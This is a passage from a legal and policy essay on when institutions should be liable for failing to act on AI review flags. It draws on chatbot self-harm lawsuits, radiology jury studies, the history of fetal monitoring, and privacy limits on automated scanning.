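Causation may be just as difficult. The claimants have to show that the police would probably have acted on a report and that this would have prevented an attack eight months later. In *Tarasoff*, the police detained Poddar and then released him. The ban cut the attacker off from one account but did not make her less dangerous, and OpenAI says it did not find her second account in time. A court might therefore ask whether OpenAI should have looked for a new account from a user it had banned for discussing violence. Such a search would have intruded less on privacy than a call to the police, and OpenAI says it has since improved its detection of repeat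 offenders.

### Flags without a person to read them

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped" his decline. According to Tech Policy Press, they claim that the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. But the last photograph he sent, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for risk, according to Courthouse News's account of the lawsuit.

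OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. It argues that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). His case is now part of a group of lawsuits that California has brought together in San Francisco Superior Court (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). In August 2026 the judge there approved a team of lawyers to lead the claimants' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The approval was procedural, and the numbers of flags remain allegations.

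If the allegations are correct, the last photograph's score indicated no risk, but a reviewer who saw all 377 flags from one teenager would have been alarmed. A company that reviews each message separately can therefore miss a pattern in its own records.

The least burdensome response in Raine's case also differs from the one at issue in Tumbler Ridge. To warn the police, OpenAI would have had to decide that a user was dangerous and disclose private conversations. To protect Raine, it could have had the software end the conversation or connect him with a crisis line, without staff reading anything. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which at 800 million users is about 1.2 million people. If a trained person spent 20 minutes on each of them every week, the company would need about 10,000 full-time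 staff. The burden defence is therefore much stronger against a duty to have people read all these conversations than against a duty to make the software respond safely.

Other suits differ in how much the company knew. A woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says in its defence that it could not have known what the gunman planned. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, the claimant says she reported an alleged stalker to the company herself and it did nothing, according to Poritz's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. If she is right, OpenAI was warned about an identifiable victim and the warning did not depend on its software, which brings her case closer to *Tarasoff*.

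### A radiologist who overrules the software

Some flags are wrong, so a careful professional has to dismiss those, but jurors may punish a professional who dismisses a correct one. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested this with 282 adults in a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the participants read about a 50-year-old patient with signs of a stroke. A doctor wanted to give the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which is dangerous if the brain is bleeding, so the doctor ordered a CT scan first. AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient received the drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible brain damage.

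In one version of the scenario, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing about the flag, and 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care. In the other, the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the flag, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times, and 74 of 140 participants (52.9%) found a breach. The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The 52.9% was close to what the team had found in scenarios without AI.

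Jurors were not irrational to treat the two versions differently, even though the patient suffered the same injury in both. A radiologist who looks twice has taken more care, and the first reading shows that the radiologist formed an independent opinion. A hospital that requires two readings gets that evidence but uses more of its radiologists' time. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes this as a trade-off that each practice has to resolve for itself.

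Earlier experiments by the same team used the same hypothetical case. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist for missing the bleed when the AI had also missed it than when the AI had flagged it. They were also more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong. Bernstein suggests that without that knowledge, people may have "magical thinking about AI" and believe it to be more accurate than it is. An institution that measures its software's error rates therefore gains evidence that could help it in court and learns more about whether the software works.

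These studies cannot show how often hospitals would lose real cases. Participants read a short description and answered a question online, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. Most real malpractice claims also settle without a jury. Participants considered one scan and one kind of mistake, so their answers may not apply to a bank employee who dismisses a fraud alert. The 2026 study also did not test why the second reading helped, or whether it would help when the AI misses the problem.

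Still, radiologists may respond to the risk even if it is smaller than the studies suggest. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists who overrule the AI and turn out to be wrong will have that decision held against them. A radiologist who always defers to the flag avoids that risk, since patients are unlikely to sue over a follow-up scan that finds nothing, but the result is unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. Bernstein adds that when the AI is wrong, it can lead radiologists into errors they would not have made alone, so deferring to it does not always protect patients either.

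### Why an institution might prefer not to look

The law professor Jennifer Arlen described the underlying incentive in a 1994 article on the potentially perverse effects of corporate criminal liability. A company that monitors its employees deters some crimes, but it also produces evidence of those that still happen. If it is liable for every crime that the authorities discover, its expected penalty is

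N × q × F

where N is the number of crimes, q is the chance that the authorities detect each one and F is the fine. Monitoring lowers N but can raise q. If it halved the number of crimes and tripled the chance of detection, the expected penalty would rise by half, and a company that cared only about money would monitor less.

The same can happen with AI review. Suppose that, at the institution with 95,000 unread files, one in ten customers harmed by an unflagged error recovers the $20,000 loss. If the institution's own software flagged the error and nobody acted, six in ten recover it, because the flag is good evidence of breach and causation. These rates are invented, and the table leaves out legal costs.

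| What the institution does | Cost of review and follow-up | Customers' losses before compensation | Damages it pays | Its total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not review the files | $0 | $1,200,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Runs the AI and ignores the flags | $47,500 | $1,200,000 | $600,000 | $647,500 |
| Runs the AI and reads every flagged file | $239,300 | $240,000 | $24,000 | $263,300 |

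Reading every flagged file is best overall, since it prevents $960,000 of loss for $239,300. But the institution does best if it doesn't run the AI at all. If a new law required it only to run the AI, and it had nobody to read the flags, it would move from the first row to the second. Its costs would rise more than fivefold, and the same 60 customers would suffer the same errors. More of them would get compensation, but the damages could use up money that might have paid for readers.

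### Making it safer to look

A partial remedy is to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court treated this as wilful blindness, the test for which is that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An institution that tried AI review, saw it find serious errors and switched it off to avoid a record might meet that test. One that never tried it probably would not, because carelessness is not enough.

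Ordinary negligence can reach further, because a court can find that an institution should have looked. In the example, reviewing files and following up costs the institution less than not looking if more than about 22% of customers harmed by an unread file can recover damages. A duty to review would help raise that share, although customers would still have to prove that the review would have caught the error in their file. The duty must include follow-up, or the institution could satisfy it by running the AI and leaving the flags unread.

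Lawmakers can also reward institutions that report what they find. Arlen and Reinier Kraakman proposed in 1997 that companies pay lower penalties if they monitor, report and cooperate. The reduction has to be large enough that a company expects to pay less after reporting a problem than after hiding it. Under a policy that the US Justice Department's criminal division revised in 2025, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that promptly reports its own wrongdoing, cooperates and puts things right, barring aggravating circumstances. But prosecutors can only waive penalties they control. A bank that reports its errors may still have to compensate its customers, and the report may help them sue.

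A stronger protection would keep the results of self-audits out of court. In 2005, Congress gave hospitals a version of this protection by making certain safety analyses that they send to specialist organisations confidential and mostly unusable in lawsuits. American courts have been reluctant to create a general protection themselves. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman sought a shipping company's routine safety reviews. A federal appeals court rejected the company's claim that the reviews were privileged, partly because it doubted that companies would stop doing such reviews just because claimants might see them.

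That doubt is reasonable for a ship owner, who also wants to avoid accidents, but less so for an institution whose errors harm only its customers. Even so, a protection that covered every flag would hide the evidence that victims most need. The Tumbler Ridge claimants allege that they learned of the flagged account only because OpenAI employees told a newspaper. Lawmakers could instead protect tests of how well a review works, such as an estimate of how many errors it misses. Claimants could still obtain any flag about their own case and the record of what staff did with it. Institutions could then test their software without creating evidence that every future claimant could use against them.

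An institution may still lack the staff to read every flagged file. Suppose it can read only 500 of the 4,795. If staff pick them at random, they will find about five of the 48 errors. If the AI ranks the files by risk and the top 500 contain 24 errors, staff will prevent $480,000 of loss with the same amount of reading. The institution should therefore choose a threshold before the flags arrive, based on the harm at stake as well as the number of staff, and record its reasons. A court could then consider whether the threshold was reasonable, including whether the institution should have hired more readers. A court could examine OpenAI's defence that the Tumbler Ridge account fell below its threshold for telling the police in the same way, and the company would have to justify where it set that threshold.

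## Can a higher standard make care worse?

A higher standard can make care worse. A well-documented example is electronic fetal monitoring, the continuous recording of a baby's heartbeat during labour. American hospitals adopted it for most births before good evidence supported it, and fear of lawsuits then made it hard to give up. Trials have found that it leads to more caesareans without clearly reducing deaths or cerebral palsy. Critics of a higher standard for AI review can reasonably worry that the same thing would happen again.

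### How a heart monitor became the standard of care

Doctors have listened to babies' heartbeats during labour since the nineteenth century. An abnormal heartbeat may mean that the baby is short of oxygen, in which case a quick delivery might prevent brain damage. Doctors listen at intervals, which is a kind of sampling. In the late 1960s hospitals began using machines that record the heartbeat continuously, through an ultrasound device on the mother's abdomen or an electrode on the baby's scalp.

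*Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care* (Gibson, 2008) traces how quickly electronic fetal monitors spread. American hospitals had about 1,000 of them in 1972, and four years later 99% of teaching hospitals had one. Doctors used them in 43% of births in 1980, 62% in 1988 and 85% in 2002. *Electronic fetal monitoring, cerebral palsy, and caesarean section* (Nelson, Sartwelle and Rouse, 2016) explains that the developers originally intended the monitors only for births where the baby seemed to be at increased risk.

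Enthusiasts predicted that monitoring would halve brain injuries at birth. They were so confident that early plans for trials collapsed, because doctors thought it unethical to leave a control group unmonitored. Gibson reports that the researcher who ran the first randomised trial, in 1976, only wanted figures that would persuade reluctant mothers. To the researcher's surprise, monitoring made no difference to the babies.

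By then American doctors were facing many more lawsuits, and the monitors produced a paper record for lawyers to argue over. An Oklahoma jury made what was then the state's largest malpractice award against a doctor who had not used a monitor at a 1978 birth. By 1987 researchers were calling monitoring the generally accepted standard of care. Even doctors who publicly supported listening at intervals admitted they would keep using monitors in their own practices.

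Gibson accepts that fear of lawsuits was not the only cause. Doctors sincerely believed in the machines, manufacturers promoted them, and *Life* magazine ran admiring photographs in 1969. Fear of lawsuits better explains why monitoring survived the trials. *Continuous External Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring During Labor* (Dakkak, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as standard care. Its example is a healthy woman in labour with her third child, who asks whether she can take the monitor off to shower.

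### What the trials found

*Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* (Alfirevic, Gyte and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 13 trials, involving more than 37,000 women, for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Twelve of the trials compared continuous monitoring with listening to the baby's heartbeat at intervals. The table gives rounded rates per 1,000 births.

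| Outcome | Listening at intervals | Continuous monitoring | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of the baby during or soon after birth | 3 | 3 | 0.86 (0.59 to 1.23) |
| Seizures in the newborn | 3 | 1 to 2 | 0.50 (0.31 to 0.80) |
| Cerebral palsy | 3 | 4 | 1.75 (0.84 to 3.63) |
| Caesarean | 36 | 59 | 1.63 (1.29 to 2.07) |
| Delivery with instruments such as forceps | 102 | 118 | 1.15 (1.01 to 1.33) |

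A relative risk below 1 favours monitoring, but if the interval includes 1, the difference could be due to chance. Monitoring therefore reduced seizures and increased operations, with no clear effect on deaths or cerebral palsy. Dakkak and colleagues calculate that monitoring 667 women prevents one seizure and causes 15 extra caesareans. Nobody knows whether preventing those seizures has any lasting benefit for the babies.

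False alarms are a large part of the problem. Alfirevic and colleagues cite a study of traces with worrying patterns in which 99.8% of the alarms for cerebral palsy were false. The AI's flags were almost as unreliable in the earlier example of an institution with 95,000 unread files, where 99% were false. But each false flag there cost only the $40 needed to have someone read the file, whereas a false alarm in a labour ward can lead to an unscheduled caesarean. Gibson reports that more than one in seven of these operations has complications.

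The evidence against monitoring has limits. Most of the trials predate 1994, and only two measured cerebral palsy. An analysis cited in *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making* found that monitoring cut the odds of a death attributed to lack of oxygen in labour by 58%, though the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 83%. Total deaths barely differed, so any such benefit must be small in absolute terms.

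More importantly for AI review, no trial compared monitoring with no check at all. The trials suggest that continuous monitoring adds little when a competent person already listens every 15 minutes or so. They are much weaker evidence about records that nobody reads, like the X-rays at Portsmouth.

Software that reads the traces has not solved the problem so far. Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017) ran a trial at 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland, reported in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*. All the women had continuous monitoring, and for half of them software also read the trace and alerted staff to problems. According to *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance*, the trial enrolled 46,042 women and found no significant difference in the babies' health at birth or their development up to age two.

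The same staff cared for both groups, so they may have applied what they learned from the software to everyone. *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* offers another explanation, that early systems mostly copied the rules people already used and so worked like a second reader with the same instructions. Frasch, Evans and Steer (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and the future of fetal heart rate monitoring*, complain of a "false positive pipeline" that leads to surgery, but think better AI could fix it. They may be right, but obstetricians in the 1970s also assumed that more information would help, and a court should want a clinical trial before it requires the new software.

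### How caution becomes compulsory

Gibson attributes the continued use of fetal monitoring to a process he calls doctrinal feedback. Suppose a doctor examines a swollen lymph node and is nearly certain it is only infected. She orders an ultrasound anyway, because a jury might disagree with her. If enough doctors do the same, the ultrasound becomes ordinary practice, and a doctor who omits it risks being found negligent. The cautious doctor then adds a biopsy to stay safely above the standard of care, and the standard can rise again.

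He compares this to a speed limit that resets to the average speed of recent traffic. If drivers distrust the police radar and stay a little below the limit, the limit will keep falling.

This process happens only when the standard follows common practice and defendants regularly do more than it requires. They are likely to do more if the standard is vague and extra care costs them little compared with a lawsuit. Doctors are often in this position, since insurers pay for the tests and patients rarely sue over an unnecessary one. Alfirevic and colleagues cite research in which maternity staff valued the trace as proof that could protect them from criticism and lawsuits, even though they recognised it gave false security.

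AI review could fit the description even better, because the software is cheap and other people bear much of the harm from false flags. In the earlier example, the AI flags 5% of sound files and catches 48 of the 60 errors. Suppose a nervous competitor lowers its threshold, so that its AI flags 8% and catches 50. Catching the two additional errors saves $40,000, but reading the additional flagged files costs $114,000. If other institutions copy the competitor, a standard based on custom will eventually require everyone to waste money this way.

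A cost-benefit standard would stop this at the first step, because the institution could show that the lower threshold costs more than it saves. The risk is therefore greatest in American medicine, where courts have traditionally followed custom, and smaller for banks. English professionals also have some protection, because under *Bolam* a doctor can rely on a responsible minority that has not lowered its threshold.

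Gibson is less optimistic about the cost-benefit standard. Jurors may assume that a check must be worthwhile if most doctors perform it, and there may be no good evidence to the contrary. Judges can also misjudge the costs and benefits. After studies had begun to show the weaknesses of fetal monitoring, its promoters cited *Helling v. Carey*, the glaucoma case, as a reason to keep using it.

The standard therefore limits the use of a check only if someone has measured the check's benefit, and they should measure it before the check becomes normal. Sweden's MASAI trial compared AI-supported mammogram reading with ordinary double reading while many hospitals still used double reading. A bank could similarly leave a random group of payments out of its AI review and compare the losses. Once every bank reviews everything, leaving payments out would look careless, just as leaving women unmonitored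 looked unethical in the 1970s.

A standard based on custom can also block better methods. *Torts and innovation* (Parchomovsky, 2008) describes a hypothetical doctor whose new way of stabilising injured patients harms 2% of them, compared with 5% under the usual method. Doctors may win every lawsuit if they use the usual method but pay damages for each failure if they use the new one. An institution that redesigned its forms to prevent errors, instead of buying AI to find them, could face the same problem. The essay's first proposed remedy is a pure cost-benefit test.

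Excessive caution in medicine may have some benefit. Gibson cites research suggesting that only about one in 50 patients injured by negligence makes a claim, so doctors' exaggerated fear of lawsuits may partly make up for how rarely they face one. But he considers any such balance accidental. The extra caution may also go into unnecessary scans while the carelessness that injures patients continues elsewhere.

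### Precautions that someone has to remember

Even a worthwhile check can create new ways to be negligent. Grady wrote that new technologies "take risk from nature and transform it into potential liability" (quoted in Jacobson, 2004, *Medical Liability and the Culture of Technology*). A 1988 article by Grady explains why by distinguishing durable precautions, which an institution takes once, from nondurable ones, which someone has to remember each time. Buying a dialysis machine is a durable precaution, while connecting each patient properly and watching the machine are nondurable. Before dialysis existed, nobody was at fault when a patient's kidneys failed, but now a nurse who forgets to check the machine may be.

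De Mot and Depoorter (2010), in *Technology & Torts*, turned this idea into a formal model. An institution chooses how much to spend on training, *m*, which determines the share of occasions, *R*, on which staff remember a precaution. Its total cost is

*m* + *R* × *N* × *x* + (1 − *R*) × *N* × P × L

where *N* is the number of occasions, *x* is the cost of the precaution each time, P is the probability of harm if staff forget it, and L is the loss.

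In their example, a nurse has to check a machine 500 times a year, at a cost of $100 per check. Each skipped check carries a 2% chance of a loss, valued at $100,000 in their calculation. With $5,000 of training, the nurse remembers 99% of the checks, and the total cost is $64,500, including $10,000 of expected harm. With $25,000 of training, the nurse remembers them all, but the total rises to $75,000, so it is cheaper to accept five lapses a year.

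A court that looks at only one lapse sees that the missed check would have cost $100 and prevented $2,000 of expected harm, so omitting it was negligent under the Hand formula. The institution can therefore be liable for lapses even if eliminating them would have been too expensive. De Mot and Depoorter, following earlier writers, call these cases "pockets of strict liability" within negligence.

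Staff have to remember a durable precaution only once, and doing so prevents harm on all 500 occasions. In the model, they are therefore less likely to forget it, provided that its total burden is no higher than that of the repeated version. Technology that adds repeated tasks produces more lapses and more liability. Lawsuits can make this worse, because a nurse afraid of forgetting one machine may check it so often that she forgets another. The model is theoretical, and De Mot and Depoorter note that repeating a task can make it habitual and so less burdensome.

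AI review combines durable and nondurable precautions. The reading is mostly durable, because once an institution has set up the software, nobody has to remember to read each file. Staff still have to keep the settings up to date, which TD Bank and HSBC failed to do. Handling the flags is nondurable. If staff mishandled 1% of the 4,795 flags in the example, they would make about 48 mistakes a year, though only about one every two years would involve a real error.

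That one mistake would be easier to sue over than an unnoticed error, because the flag would be on record. But the institution's customers would suffer far fewer losses, so care would have improved.

Care can get worse for some customers if checking the flags takes staff time away from other work. Suppose the institution hires nobody, and the staff who used to read 5,000 high-risk files now have to read the flagged files too, with about half as long for each file. They used to find 40 errors. The combined pile contains 88, so they will find more than before unless they miss more than about 55%. If they catch 60%, they will find 53 errors but miss 16 that they would previously have caught, leaving the customers affected by those 16 worse off.

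Institutions can partly address this by making follow-up harder to skip. If the software holds a flagged payment until someone records a decision, staff can't forget the flag, though they can still decide carelessly. Courts can help by considering how well the whole system works, as the Georgia court did when a nightclub's guards missed one weapon. If staff correctly handle 99% of flags and doing better would cost more than it saved, a single lapse is weak evidence that the institution was careless.

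### When people rely on the software

People may also get worse at a task that software helps them with. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

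The share of these unaided procedures in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though the true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study covered 1,443 procedures but was not randomised, so the patients or other conditions may have differed between the two periods. The result is a reason to measure unaided performance, but it is not enough to show that AI caused the decline.

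Evidence about trainees is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors. AI could plausibly teach beginners what to look for and make experienced doctors less attentive, but studies this small or short cannot establish either.

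Loss of skill matters most when the software is unavailable. If AI raised detection by six percentage points when it was running, and loss of skill lowered it by six when it was not, patients would gain overall as long as AI ran in more than half of procedures. Doctors would still do worse during a long outage than they did before AI. *How artificial intelligence could redefine the responsible practice of medicine* (2026), a commentary by two lawyers in Physicians Practice, warns that AI raises the level of care expected of doctors while reducing their incentive to maintain the skills they need without it. It recommends that trainees learn the basic skills before relying on AI.

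Fetal monitoring shows how loss of skill can also make a bad standard hard to reverse. Listening at intervals requires someone at the bedside, whereas staff can watch a trace from another room. Gibson reports that by 2008 younger staff had probably never learned to monitor a baby by listening. A hospital that wanted to return to the older method would have had to retrain its staff and hire more of them. An institution that adopts AI review should therefore have people keep reading a random sample of files unaided. This costs money, but it preserves the skill and provides a check on the software.

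Relying on what software finds can also mislead doctors. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that AI helps doctors find more adenomas, especially very small ones, but also leads them to remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, growths whose removal may do nothing to prevent cancer. Long-term studies have not yet shown whether finding more small adenomas saves lives. A court that required AI because it detects more would be relying on the same kind of indirect evidence that made fetal monitoring look promising.

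### Small institutions

A single standard could hurt small institutions most. In the earlier example, an institution with only 10,000 files a year would gain $72,000 from AI review, less than the $100,000 in fixed costs. If a court required the review anyway, the institution and its customers would together be $28,000 a year worse off.

The institution might respond by closing the service. A village clinic could avoid leaving X-rays unread by no longer offering them, but some of its patients would then have to travel and others would go without. The court that set the standard would probably never hear a case about this harm, because patients can rarely sue over a service a clinic has chosen not to offer.

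A small institution might buy the cheapest tool that lets it say it uses AI. If that tool caught only 15% of errors and flagged 5% of files without errors, following up the flags would cost about $19,000 and prevent $18,000 of loss, so the tool would not be worth using even if it were free. A small institution is also less able to discover this, because it has few known errors to test the tool on.

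Hospitals already buy some technology partly for legal protection. In WHYY's *Investigating the high rates of C-sections*, the *New York Times* reporter Sarah Kliff says hospitals keep using fetal monitors partly because they fear lawsuits, and also for business and efficiency reasons. According to Liberation News, a partisan outlet summarising the newspaper's reporting, a hospital lawyer told executives that doubling up on monitoring technology "just looks good" for preventing lawsuits. The outlet also says that one supplier claimed 50 studies supported its AI monitoring, then withdrew the claim after a reporter asked for the sources.

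The Hand formula avoids much of this problem if a court applies it to the particular defendant. The danger comes from a standard based on what large institutions do. Jacobson proposes letting doctors consider costs, benefits and available resources when deciding whether to adopt a technology. The objection is that patients of a poor hospital would then have weaker legal protection, so the law would still need to set a minimum level of safety.

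Small institutions also sometimes need AI review most. A large hospital can ask a second radiologist to look at a film, but a small one may have nobody to read it. If a supplier charges per film and a larger hospital has already tested the software on similar patients, the small hospital's fixed costs fall and much of this argument no longer holds.

### When the harms outweigh the gains

A higher standard is most likely to do harm if a competent person already does the check and a false flag leads to drastic action. Both were true of fetal monitoring. In the 95,000-file example, the review's entire gain would disappear if staff acted on one in 20 false flags and each mistake did about $3,000 of harm. An institution that freezes accounts as soon as the software flags them could easily do that much harm.

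The harms can also outweigh the gains if the institution adds no staff and existing staff neglect more valuable work, or if customary practice keeps raising the number of flags after extra flags stop being worthwhile. These problems are less likely where nobody reads the records now, a flag leads only to a second look, and the institution has people to do it. A court could reasonably expect AI review in those circumstances once tests on similar records had shown that it worked. In a labour ward, where a false alarm can lead to surgery, a court should also want evidence that acting on the flags makes patients healthier.

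## When should an institution not check everything?

An institution should usually not check everything when checking means watching other people instead of reviewing its own work. Having software read a hospital's unreported X-rays might cost half a dollar per item, and so might having it read employees' private messages. The low price is a much better argument for reading the X-rays, because the hospital is looking for its own mistakes and its patients want it to find them, whereas an employer reading private messages is looking for its employees' mistakes.

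### What a clean result costs

A patient loses nothing when a hospital's software finds no problem on an X-ray, but an employer that finds nothing in a message has still read it. Surveillance harms everyone it covers, including people it never flags, and cheaper software does not reduce that harm.

The Hand formula can account for this. In the 95,000-file example, the review's net gain was about $7.60 per file. If having a file read did more than $7.60 of harm to the person it concerned, the institution would not owe the review. For loan files that staff already handle, the harm is probably close to zero. But if each file were a year of someone's private messages, many people would put the harm far above $7.60.

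Some reviews fall into both categories. An energy supplier that checks recorded sales calls for lies is reviewing its own selling and also watching its sales staff. A bank is checking whether it pays out correctly when it compares signatures on cheques, but it is judging its customers when it looks for money laundering. Banks have a duty to watch for laundering because legislators expressly imposed one, not because a court inferred it from the price of software.

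### When high cost protected privacy

People used to have some privacy because following them was expensive. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine justices of the US Supreme Court agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. The majority based this on the physical attachment of the device, while Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, based it on the tracking itself. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, so police would have done it only in an unusually important case. Justice Sotomayor, who joined the majority, agreed with him about long-term tracking.

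Alito gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated them in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. Secretly following a suspect with five cars cost $275 an hour. A GPS device used for 28 days cost $0.36 an hour, or $240 in total, compared with $184,800 for the five cars. A radio beeper, which the Supreme Court had allowed police to use on public roads in 1983, still cost about $105 an hour because agents had to drive behind the suspect. Bankston and Soltani proposed that a new tracking technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary, but their rule would explain why the justices treated beepers and GPS differently.

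A steep fall in the cost of checking can create a duty to check under the Hand formula, but a similar fall is a reason to restrain the police under Bankston and Soltani's rule, usually by requiring a warrant. The two can both be right because Hand was concerned with an owner's care of its own barge, and Alito with the police following someone else's car. AI makes the privacy concern more serious than the 2014 estimates suggest, because they left out the cost of analyzing the location data, which software can now cut too.

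The obvious objection is that efficient policing is good. Searching published court judgments by computer also costs far less than a tenth of what it would cost to send someone to the archive, but few people would want to require a warrant for that. Bankston and Soltani limit their rule to location tracking. The Supreme Court moved toward their position in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), when it required a warrant for a week of a suspect's phone location records and noted how cheap such tracking had become.

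Lawmakers could also set a quota on searches to replace the limit that staffing once imposed. *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes limiting the number of searches and seizures that police may carry out in a given period. Police would then have to save their searches for serious cases, as they did when each search needed a team of agents.

Cameras that read number plates are an example of checking without such limits. According to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*, the American company Flock Safety scans 20 billion vehicles a month and sends alerts to armed officers within seconds. If one scan in a million produced a wrong alert, there would be 20,000 wrong alerts a month. The Flaw blames the system for the arrest of a man named Upchurch, who received a $35,000 settlement from the officer.

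### Why platforms need not read everything

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, forbids authorities to impose a general obligation on online services to monitor what their users store or send. Authorities also may not require them to look actively for signs of illegal activity. The article makes no exception for cheap monitoring. A court that held a forum negligent for not reading every post would in effect impose the obligation that Article 8 forbids. But the forum may scan posts voluntarily, and it can become liable if it learns of illegal content and leaves it up.

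Cost was only one reason for an earlier version of this ban. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), the CJEU ruled against a Belgian court's order that an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, indefinitely and at its own expense. One reason was that the system would be complicated and costly for the provider, and AI weakens that reason. But the CJEU also objected that the filter would analyse every customer's communications and might block lawful ones, and those objections would remain even if the filter were free.

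Searching for one identified item is different from checking everything. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the CJEU allowed national courts to order Facebook to remove copies of a post that a court had already found defamatory, along with near-identical versions. Software could find these without anyone judging each post afresh. Copyright filtering under EU law works similarly.

American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, but not to search for it. A duty to search could backfire because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, but not by companies acting on their own initiative. If a statute forced companies to scan, courts might treat them as government agents and exclude what they found from criminal trials.

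### The dispute over private messages

EU privacy rules restrict what messaging services may do with the content of messages, but a temporary exemption lets them voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse. The European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) records that members rejected an extension in March by 311 votes to 228. The exemption lapsed on 3 April. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. In July the EU restored the exemption until April 2028, though not for end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

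Negotiations over a permanent law were still deadlocked in early December 2026. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known and new abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes (*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*, 2026). The Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require a judge's approval (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

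Encryption is also in dispute again. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. But Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, would drop the explicit protection for encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warns that companies could then scan messages on people's phones before they are encrypted. The two sides are due to meet again on 8 December.

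Both sides have serious supporters. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk without a quick agreement (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). Europol's director expressed grave concern in March about the exemption's expiry, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. On the other side, nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to the campaigner Patrick Breyer (2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*).

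The type of material matters more here than the price of scanning. Software can recognise a known image by comparing it with a database of confirmed ones. It has to interpret a new photograph or a conversation, and will make more mistakes doing so. If a service carried a billion messages a day, software that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would produce 10,000 false flags daily.

A false flag of this kind can do serious harm. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google's software had flagged photographs a San Francisco father had taken of his young son's groin for a doctor. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account, which held years of emails and photographs. During the argument over the extension, the European Parliament proposed a compromise under which companies could look for new images or grooming only after a concrete report from a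 user, a trusted organisation or an authority. This would have made such mistakes rarer.

### Victims have rights too

Privacy does not always come first. In 1999 someone placed an advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old Finnish boy, saying that he wanted an intimate relationship. Finnish law gave the police no way to make the internet provider identify the person responsible. In *K.U. v Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Finland had failed to protect the boy. A fraud victim could similarly argue that a thief's financial privacy should not prevent a bank from noticing the theft.

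This is a good answer to anyone who thinks private communications should be untouchable. It is a weaker argument for scanning everyone, because the Finnish police wanted to identify one person who had already done something wrong.

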